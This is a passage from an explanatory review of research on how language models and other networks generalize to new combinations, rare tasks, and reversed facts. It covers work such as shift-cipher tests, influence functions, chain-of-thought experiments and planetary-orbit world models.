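Accuracy also depended on each function's position in the training chains and on which functions appeared next to it. Pruthi and colleagues measured the mismatch between training and test as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. If sorting came first in 90 percent of training chains but 10 percent of test chains, and the same other function came first in all the rest, the divergence for that position would be 1.76 nats. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, even in models trained to write out the intermediate results.

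Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found a similar problem with shortcuts in training examples. Qwen3-8B initially had no ability in a small programming language for transforming coloured grids. They trained it on 450 examples of single operations and 100 programs labelled as needing two. It then had to write new two-operation programs from three pairs of input and output grids.

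Some programs that look like two operations need only one. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Even when a program does need two operations, the three pairs of grids may also fit a simpler program. The researchers varied both features of the training examples and measured the share of test tasks that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

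| Training programs | Grids chosen to rule out shortcuts | Grids chosen without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Need two operations | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Could use one operation | 0.6% | 0.1% |

All four versions had the same number of examples and the same "two operations" label, so neither explains the differences. With 250 good examples, the score rose to 33.6 percent, but success on three-operation programs rose to only 2.2 percent. Later reward-based training added little, and *Select and Improve* (2026) also found no gain from it when the fine-tuning data contained no combined problems.

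Ma and Anand suggest that the Skill-Mix experiments gave better results because pretraining had already exposed the models to the relevant language skills. The kind of combination may also matter, because a Skill-Mix text does not require a chain of operations. The two experiments differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate the two explanations.

Training a model to combine certain skills doesn't always teach it to combine them with others. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), two small Qwen2.5 models could combine a newly learned skill with the skills it was paired with in training, but their median success rate with other skills was 0 percent.

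### How many combinations a model needs to see

It is easier to control which combinations appear in training with image generators. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used eight combinations of shape, size and color: circles or triangles, large or small, red or blue. They trained diffusion models, a common type of image generator, on large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one property. The models also learned to draw the four missing combinations. They learned the three that are one property away from a training combination at about the 20th pass through the data, and the small blue triangle, which is two properties away, at about the 40th.

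The model failed to do this when it was trained on a different set of four combinations. Each property had appeared in training, but the only small shapes were triangles, so nothing in the images separated being small from being a triangle. When the researchers asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Adding missing combinations in later fine-tuning did not fix this, and some additions made the model forget what it had learned before.

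*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) varied the number of distinct combinations separately from the number of images per combination. Adding combinations helped more than adding images. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached the same conclusion for models that recognize images, and proved that a few combinations can be enough if a model represents each object as a sum of separate parts. Suppose a model represents a red square as a "red" vector plus a "square" vector. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, but 19 well-chosen ones determine the vectors for all 100.

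The number of different combinations each skill appears in matters for the same reason. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022), models struggled with new combinations when most of the basic commands appeared in only one or a few combined sentences. Adding a command to several combined sentences helped, but adding a definition or a single example of it didn't. Counting how often each skill appears wouldn't reveal this problem, because a common skill can still appear with only the same few others.

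Sergey Levine, a roboticist who co-founded Physical Intelligence, makes a similar argument about robots in The Peterman Post's interview *Sergey Levine*. A robot arm on an assembly line might produce data from a million car welds a month, but Levine thinks training on that data probably wouldn't produce anything more capable than a robot that welds cars.

### What the learner adds

As with column addition and the stored table of sums, success on a new combination depends partly on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Arora and Goyal's theory includes this bias through the scaling law. A program that only stored passages would not show the same fall in loss on new text. The theory is therefore only partly distributional, because the law describes the networks as well as the text.

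A network that represents the parts separately may still be unable to recombine them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds such representations in networks that do badly on new combinations, and suggests that these representations may form only for combinations in the training data. Word2vec illustrates how this could happen. Its vectors capture analogies, but it has no vector for a word missing from its training text.

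The experiments count against the literal claim that models are limited to combinations in their training data, since Okawa and colleagues' models drew small blue triangles without ever seeing one. They support the weaker claim that the distribution of combinations in the training data strongly affects which new ones a network can handle. This effect can be hard to predict. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) studied networks trained on many small artificial languages and found that slight changes to the distribution of those languages could produce networks that failed to apply rules consistently. Predicting the effect for web text would also require a list of skills and a record of which ones occur together, and nobody has either.

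Without such a record, it is hard to tell whether a surprising behaviour is a new combination. Levine recalls that in late 2024 a laundry-folding robot took out two shirts at once, separated them, put one back and folded the other. Nobody watching expected this, but Levine told The Peterman Post that, with some investigation, people could trace it to a piece of training data. The robot was repeating what it had seen if that data showed someone returning a second shirt in the middle of folding, but was combining movements if the data showed them only separately.

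## Arithmetic, ciphers and other tasks that are rare in text

It is hard to trace one surprising success back to the training data, but researchers can compare a model's performance on many equally hard tasks, some common in text and some rare. The model should do about equally well on all of them if it learned general procedures, but much better on the common ones if it mostly stored what it read.

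### The lookup-table theory

Cunningham (2026), in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, states the second view most boldly, claiming that a language model can do a task if and only if its training data contains similar enough tasks. The theory assumes that models have more training data than people but generalize worse. A task's rarity should therefore predict failure better for models than for people. Cunningham's example is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. A typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, but a typical model should be far better at chess.

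Under the theory, a model can also do a rare task if it can split the task into common ones. Few documents ask for both the product of 132 and 832 and the capital of Bolivia, but a model that can answer each question can answer both. The same reasoning suggests that longer tasks should be harder. If 2 percent of the steps in a type of work are too rare for a model, and these steps are scattered at random, the model can complete 90 percent of five-step tasks but only 36 percent of 50-step ones. Cunningham offers this as a reason models fail more often at tasks that take people longer, but the post is an unfinished draft, with this passage marked for correction.

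The theory has no measure of similarity, so anyone who tests it must choose one beforehand. An obvious candidate is how often a task appears in text. Researchers had studied the effects of this frequency for several years before Cunningham wrote.

### Common and rare versions of a task

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and tested models trained on it. They showed GPT-J-6B, which has six billion weights, two worked examples and then asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. It got 35.9 percent right overall, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. For addition, it got 88.2 percent right and the gap was 16.8 points.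 Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile.

This comparison does not control for difficulty. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and 10 × 37 is easier than 83 × 37. The gap also nearly vanished on one very easy task, converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. GPT-J-6B did this almost perfectly when given eight examples.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared tasks of more closely matched difficulty. One task was to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet, so that a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". Undoing a shift of 2 takes the same skill as undoing a shift of 3, but web text mostly contains shifts of 1, the simplest illustration; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences with a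 shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. It scored below 3 percent on every shift other than 1, 3 and 13.

GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent sentences. It decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", enciphered with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right lengths, but the sentence is otherwise made up.

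Other pairs of tasks gave similar results.

| Common version | GPT-4's accuracy | Rarer version | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of several words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | 80% | Sort them in ascending order | 82% |

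The last row is a control. GPT-4 sorted numbers equally well in ascending and descending order, so reversing an order isn't always hard for it. In a large collection of web text, descending order is mentioned only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, while alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

The likelihood of the answer mattered as well as the frequency of the task. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence but 13 percent when it was a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

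P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

If a model knew the cipher exactly, the first factor on the right-hand side would be zero for every wrong answer, so the second factor would make no difference. A model that knows the cipher imperfectly gives several answers some probability. Suppose the message fits the correct answer 20 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common in English. The model then favours the wrong answer by five to one.

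In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where 34 + 28 is 63 because carrying starts at nine, and to judge whether chess openings were legal if the knights and bishops swapped starting positions. They used separate questions, such as which number follows another in base 9, to check whether the models understood the new rules. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and beat chance on most of the altered tasks, but it did consistently worse than on the originals. Giving it 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap, which remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

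Wu and colleagues accept that the altered tasks may be harder in themselves, since base 11 needs one more digit than base 10. But all the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which is easily explained by frequency, because programmers use bases 8 and 16 and so they appear more often in text. If extra digits were the reason, the models should have done worse in base 16, which needs six, than in base 11.

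### A missing procedure or a noisy one

GPT-4 could have failed at a shift of 2 because it had no general procedure for shift ciphers, only stored knowledge of the common ones. If so, it should score near zero on every uncommon shift. Or it could have had a general procedure that often went wrong and favoured familiar tasks and likely answers. In that case, it should fail more often when the procedure needs more steps.

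Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with seven-letter words and all 25 shifts. They had GPT-4 write out each decoded letter before giving the whole word, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 averaged 32 percent with these written steps, but scored zero on most shifts without them.

Its accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. Moving a letter back 25 places is the same as moving it forward one, so the shortest route for a shift of n has

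min(n, 26 − n)

places. Suppose each place carries a 1 percent risk of error. A seven-letter word would then come out right 93 percent of the time with a shift of 25, 81 percent with a shift of 3, and 43 percent with a shift of 12. A table of stored shifts would not produce this pattern. A shift of 13 is the longest route of all, yet accuracy jumped there, which points to memory of the most common cipher. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 did the equivalent task almost perfectly, so it could do the arithmetic that decoding requires.

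GPT-4's final word did not always match the letters it had written out. With a shift of 4 and nonsense words as the answers, it wrote all the letters correctly in 21 of 100 cases but then gave a different word in 14 of those, much as someone might correct S, T, A, Z to "stay". The same tendency helped when the answers were common words. GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong in 74 cases but still gave the right word in 34 of them.

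These results favour a noisy procedure, with memory and a preference for likely words also affecting the outcome. But GPT-4 needed to write the steps down. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to think of each letter but write only an asterisk, its accuracy fell to roughly what it was without any steps. Both explanations can therefore be right about GPT-4, which had little or no usable procedure for most rare shifts when it had to answer at once, and a noisy one when it could work letter by letter.

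The lookup-table theory can explain this result if moving one letter a few places counts as a common task. But then the frequency of the whole task no longer predicts success, and the theory also has to predict which tasks a model can split into steps and how many errors it will make in those steps.

### The same tests on a reasoning model

In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated many of their tests on it. It scored 100 percent at joining first letters and 99.9 percent at joining second letters, while GPT-4 had scored 76 and 3 percent. On all five kinds of task that had a common and a rare version, o1-preview scored similarly on both.

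The gap returned on harder problems. When all the words in a list began with *i*, so that sorting them depended on later letters, o1-preview did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did worse with 12 than with 13 when the answer was less likely. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely.

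It also used far more tokens on the rare cipher and the second-letter task than on their common versions, even where accuracy was nearly identical. On the easier problems, rarity no longer stopped the model from succeeding, but it could still increase the number of tokens the model needed.

This is strong evidence that a model trained mainly on web text can do such tasks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of frequency, because OpenAI has not published the tasks it used in reinforcement learning, and a cipher that is rare on the web may have been common there. o1-preview is also two years old, so its scores don't show the limits of current models. It was already close to perfect on several of these tests, so a repeat with a current model would need much harder problems to reveal any remaining effect of frequency.

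### Documents that show how

If a model learns a procedure from text, documents that demonstrate the method should matter more to its calculations than documents that contain the answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with influence functions. These estimate how the log-probability of a model's answer would change if one training document counted for slightly more:

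influence = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the document, ∇f is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so the researchers approximated it. As a check, they removed the most influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

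They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 that required simple mathematics. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. But for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a search of the rest of the 5 million documents found the result of an individual step, such as 7 − 4 = 3.

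The documents that influenced answers to mathematics questions often showed a method. One task was to find the slope of a line through two points, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Documents that gave this formula or implemented it in code ranked among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next.

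The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens of the training text, so it could have missed the most influential documents for mathematics. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant. They also treated the attention patterns as fixed and ignored the fine-tuning data. They chose kinds of problem that the models already solved at least 80 percent of the time, so the findings apply to easy calculations, while the largest frequency gaps occur on tasks that models find hard.

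Within those limits, the result means that a distributional theory should count how often the text demonstrates the method rather than how often each particular sum occurs. These models still depended on their data, but counts of particular sums would miss much of that dependence.

### Joining facts that never appear together

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model even though the steps add no information about the world. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) attribute the benefit to the fact that text often mentions closely related things together. For example, a page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages link France directly to the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two associations it has seen often instead of one it has rarely seen.

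In terms of probabilities, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Suppose 90 percent of storm warnings are followed by high wind, and ferries stop on 80 percent of windy days and 10 percent of calm ones. The chance that ferries stop after a warning is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73 percent, and a model can work this out even if no document mentions both warnings and ferries.

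Prystawski and colleagues prove that intermediate steps reduce systematic error in a simple case, a chain of variables where the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. For a pair never seen together, the learner's direct estimate is a uniform guess. Its estimate through the intermediate variables is a weighted average of the true probability, with weight λ, and the uniform guess, with weight 1 − λ. Its squared error is then (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate, or 4 percent of it when λ is 0.8.

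They then trained small transformers on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training sample showed only a cluster of closely connected variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. The transformers were much more accurate on those pairs if they first generated values for other variables. Irrelevant variables did not help, but when the transformers chose the variables themselves, they did about as well as with an ideal set chosen for them.

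Answering step by step made little difference when each training sample showed almost every variable, or when the variables in a cluster had little influence on one another. Direct answers were already close to perfect for pairs of variables that occurred together in the clusters. A network trained on nearly complete samples, including the tested pairs, needed more than three times as much training for its direct answers to match the accuracy of the step-by-step answers from a network trained on clusters.

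This explains how a model could do the divisible tasks that the lookup-table theory allows for. The model could answer a question that never appears in the training text, as long as each link in a chain of steps is common there. The explanation also makes a more specific prediction than the theory does, that removing one link from the text will make the model fail even if every other part of the question is familiar.

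### Whether the steps carry over to new tasks

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that written reasoning works only near the training distribution. They trained networks from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The networks had to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate string. They were always right on pairs they had seen in training. After training on three of the four possible ordered pairs, they got the fourth fully right 0.01 percent of the time.

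On that fourth pair, the networks always wrote the correct intermediate string and almost always followed it with the wrong answer. In another test, they learned the two operations in one order and then had to apply them in the other. They always wrote the wrong intermediate string, but their answer was still always right because the order doesn't affect the result. In both cases, the written steps were a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that writing out the reasoning improves the accuracy of full-sized reasoning models, but that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model.

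Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and B, then with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The theorem guarantees good results when the distributions are close, but it doesn't predict bad ones when they are far apart. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the right side of the inequality is at least B, which the loss can never exceed anyway. A network that had learned both operations perfectly would also satisfy the inequality, so the case for a "mirage" depends on the experiments.

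The main experiment used only two operations, so the networks had very little variety from which to learn that any operation can follow any other. Earlier experiments on combinations of skills suggest that such variety matters a great deal. The networks also generalized quickly when further training included examples of the new kind, even though these made up only about 0.015 percent of the data.

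In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that a network with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. The current version of the paper he criticizes weakens this objection, because it reports the same dependence on distance from the training data in models with up to 14 billion weights. His objection to the task itself is harder to answer. Reasoning models often write "wait" and try another approach, but a fixed sequence of letter operations does not call for that. Goedecke describes carrying out such a sequence as computation, and thinks that reasoning probably requires language. Prystawski and colleagues' networks are a partial counterexample, since they chose useful intermediate steps without natural language, but their task did not require them to notice and correct mistakes either.

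Goedecke also points out that Zhao and colleagues compare models with an ideal reasoner rather than with people, who also do worse outside their own fields. Supporting the lookup-table theory requires a comparison with people, because the theory is that rarity hurts models more than it hurts people. Wu and colleagues only hypothesize that people could adapt to altered rules if they had enough time.

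## Predicting planetary orbits without learning the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits has also learned the law of gravity. They used simulated orbits, so they knew exactly what procedure had produced the data. Nobody can write down the procedure that produced a web page, which makes it hard to check whether a language model has learned it.

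The two can come apart, as they did in the history of astronomy. Kepler predicted the planets' positions very well by describing their paths as ellipses, but could not explain why they followed such paths. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that also applies to other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

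### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote each system as a sequence of positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets don't move.

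The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets. Its predictions for the other points were poor. The researchers had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, so the masses could not have been the obstacle. The transformer only had to learn that the force points towards the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance.

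In a second test, the transformer learned to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a control, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then recovered Newton's law all five times.

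The control had an advantage. A planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's own mass, m₁, so the transformer, which received only positions, could hardly work it out. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal both masses, but the resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

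### Testing a model with many small tasks

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. Many functions can fit a small set of examples, and the one a model learns shows its inductive bias.

The simplest version uses a walker on a short line of positions. The model reads a list of moves (left, right or stay). Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers assign each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples of moves and labels. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If the model keeps track of position, each copy should give the same label to any two lists of moves that end in the same place, and often different labels to lists that end in different places.

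Networks trained to predict legal moves did well on this test when the line was very short, but did worse as it grew to five positions. The transformer did worse than the four other designs. The orbit version of the test used the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies in place of the position on the line, and simple functions of those quantities as the labels. The transformer often made similar predictions for solar systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in similar states.

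The board game Othello gave a more mixed result. A transformer trained on 20 million games had a legal move as its top prediction 99.9 percent of the time. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure training on games had not helped. But when both networks learned to judge which player had more pieces, the trained one reached 95.6 percent accuracy and the untrained one 75.4 percent. The trained network had evidently learned something useful about the board that the earlier scores did not capture.

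Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal next. Their transformer was better at telling two boards apart when the legal moves differed (0.63) than when they were the same (0.46). This makes sense for a network trained only to predict the next move. It receives all the earlier moves as input at every turn, so it may never need to store a complete board.

The researchers also gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining values were poor, although their training text contained a lot of physics. The test used only five solar systems.

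### The data, the network or the test

The orbits contained enough information to recover the force up to a constant. Vafa and colleagues point to an earlier network that had Newton's laws of motion built into its design and recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. Three papers from 2026 therefore looked for the cause of the failure in the network, its training or the test.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way positions entered the network. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training with a random vector, so the network has to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. In the original transformer it had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout, a weighted sum of the numbers in each bin's vector, accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates. In a simpler experiment with waves, the unexplained share was about

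0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Ten times as many bins therefore require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as plain numbers. At first, small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the inputs during training fixed this, and the network then predicted orbits better than versions that used bins.

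They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Two are enough to apply Newton's law, because over a short time step Δ

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ² × acceleration

and gravity determines the acceleration from the current position. When the network saw only two positions, a linear readout of its internal activity accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation in force. With 100 positions, that figure was about 90 percent, but readouts of the size and shape of the ellipse reached 99.8 percent. The second network also predicted orbits more accurately. It seems to have worked more like Kepler, fitting a curve to the past and continuing it.

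This is good evidence that different networks can learn different methods from the same orbits. But the sun in these simulations always had the same mass. If its mass varied, the same two positions could lead to different next positions, so a network would need at least three positions. The two-position version would therefore not work unchanged on the original solar systems.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning is a flawed test because it changes the network's weights and can destroy the knowledge researchers want to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear readout on the unchanged network. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the readout's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the network's own predictions after full fine-tuning. A linear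 readout of the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had computed much of the information itself.

The researchers blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the failure on our own solar system, but Vafa and colleagues' second test included stars of many masses. The 0.91 is also somewhat inflated, because Internò and colleagues chose which layer to read based on its score on the same test orbits. The formula they extracted contained 1/r² plus a leftover term, so it was not Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had also already pointed out that a readout can find information that the network doesn't use.

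*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the bins and the long context but made two other changes. It expressed positions relative to the star, and it added a training objective that made the network's representation of a planet change predictably as the planet moved. Neither change used any information about forces. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on 25 true forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions. The average cosine rose from 0.337 to 0.544, comparable to an error of 57 degrees instead of 70. The recovery is only partial, and the result comes from one pretraining seed.

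Together, these results indicate that the failure came mostly from the network's design and training, and partly from the test. The original transformer probably contained a fair estimate of the force, but it did not use that estimate after fine-tuning on a few examples. This is a real failure for someone who wants to adapt a model to new problems by fine-tuning, even if a readout can recover the estimate.

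### Two rules with the same loss

The stored table of sums and the column-adder had the same training loss, so we can't tell them apart by that measure. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position* that this problem remains even with unlimited data and a perfect score on new text from the same source.

Suppose a source produces the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb, each a third of the time. Two models both choose the number of *a*s correctly but use different rules for the *b*s:

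- Write as many *b*s as there were *a*s.
- Write as many *b*s as there were *a*s, but never more than three.

Both models give each string a probability of one third. Their loss is log 3, or 1.10 nats per string. This equals the entropy of the source, so no model can do better. But after *aaaa*, the first model writes four *b*s and the second writes three. The source never produces *aaaa*, so no amount of its text can show which model is right.

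Reizinger and colleagues tested this with a transformer trained on strings of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s. Such strings obey two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s match, and no *a* follows a *b*. They gave the transformer openings such as abaa, which break the second rule and so never occur in its training data. It still made the numbers match in 43.7 percent of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. They trained two more versions, one with extra examples that encouraged this behaviour and one with extra examples that discouraged it. All three reached the same test loss but differed widely in how often they made the numbers match.

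Very rare prompts cause nearly the same problem as prompts with zero probability, because a model can get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its average loss, as with rare sums. The problem can therefore arise even though real language models give every string some probability and web text contains many odd strings. Reizinger and colleagues use this idea to prove that a model can match Xie and colleagues' artificial language arbitrarily closely and still fail at in-context learning on long enough prompts.

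Two models that give the same output for every possible input can still differ after fine-tuning, because different sets of weights can compute the same function but respond differently to further training. The inductive bias probe could therefore give two such models different scores, so it measures more than the function a model has learned.

A complete theory must therefore describe the learner's preferences as well as the data. Reizinger and colleagues compare these preferences to a prior probability over models. If functions f and g fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule gives

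P(f | data) / P(g | data) = P(f) / P(g)

The data cancels out, leaving only the prior preference, which need not lead to the same function every time. In the grammar experiment described earlier, networks trained on the same sentences with different random seeds learned different rules.

### Whether more varied data settles the choice

One reply is that few functions fit all web text because it is so varied. For example, adding aaaabbbb to the strings above rules out the limit of three *b*s, although a limit of four still fits. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiment, training on more varied tasks pushed networks towards a general method.

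Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested a version of this reply with a map of 5,075 real cities. Park trained small transformers only on code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. Networks each trained on a different single task represented the cities quite differently, but those trained on two or three tasks developed much more similar representations, even when they had no task in common. The similarity levelled off at about 0.85, on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and size.

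This supports the idea that varied tasks narrow down what a network learns, but similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour on new problems. Park trained a network on all seven tasks and then added 100 invented cities through further training on one task at a time. After further training on measuring angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after further training on measuring distances, it could use them only for distances. Developers could face the same difficulty when they train a model on new documents.

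The type of variety in the training data also matters. Vafa and colleagues' 10 million solar systems differed in many ways, but the transformer had only one task, and nearly every orbit was an ellipse. Training on more ellipses can't favour Newton's method over Kepler's, because both predict them correctly. Adding orbits of three bodies with similar masses could favour Newton's, because such bodies generally don't follow ellipses. Liu and colleagues expect a network that computes forces to predict such unfamiliar cases better, but they did not test this.

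## What models can do with facts from new documents

Park's network could learn invented cities from new examples and still be unable to use them outside the task that introduced them. Full-sized language models have similar trouble with new text. Fine-tuning a model on a document directly rewards only a higher probability for that document's tokens. Its other effects vary widely. Sometimes the model can't answer the reverse of a question it has learned to answer, and sometimes its general behavior changes.

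### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of these people, the name always came before the description. For another 30, it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, and the researchers tested the model with questions and phrases it had not seen. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

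| Order in training | Correct when the test kept the order | Correct when the test reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set, so it had not learned even a weak link in the other direction. The researchers had also included people whose facts appeared in both orders, hoping the model would learn that such facts can be reversed. This didn't help, and neither did changing the model size or using a dataset more than ten times as large. Yet models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure doesn't come from an inability to do the logic.

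The training objective offers a likely explanation. Next-token training on "A is B" raises P(B | A). The two directions are linked by Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

and if a description B occurs only with the name A, then P(A | B) should be close to 1. But a network doesn't calculate one direction from the other. Nothing in the loss on that sentence requires P(A | B) to rise.

Results from models trained with other objectives support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns to fill gaps in text, and 0 percent for Llama, which learns only to continue it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each passage forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact, and the models became much better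 at reversals. They say the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law. Most facts are rare, and a rare fact may occur in only one order however much text developers collect.

The evidence from real facts is less direct. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a parent of 79 percent of 1,000 celebrities. Given the parents' names from the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs, it named the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts. They suspect that text usually mentions the celebrity first, but they could not check GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 might also have been trained to withhold personal information, although Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

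### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

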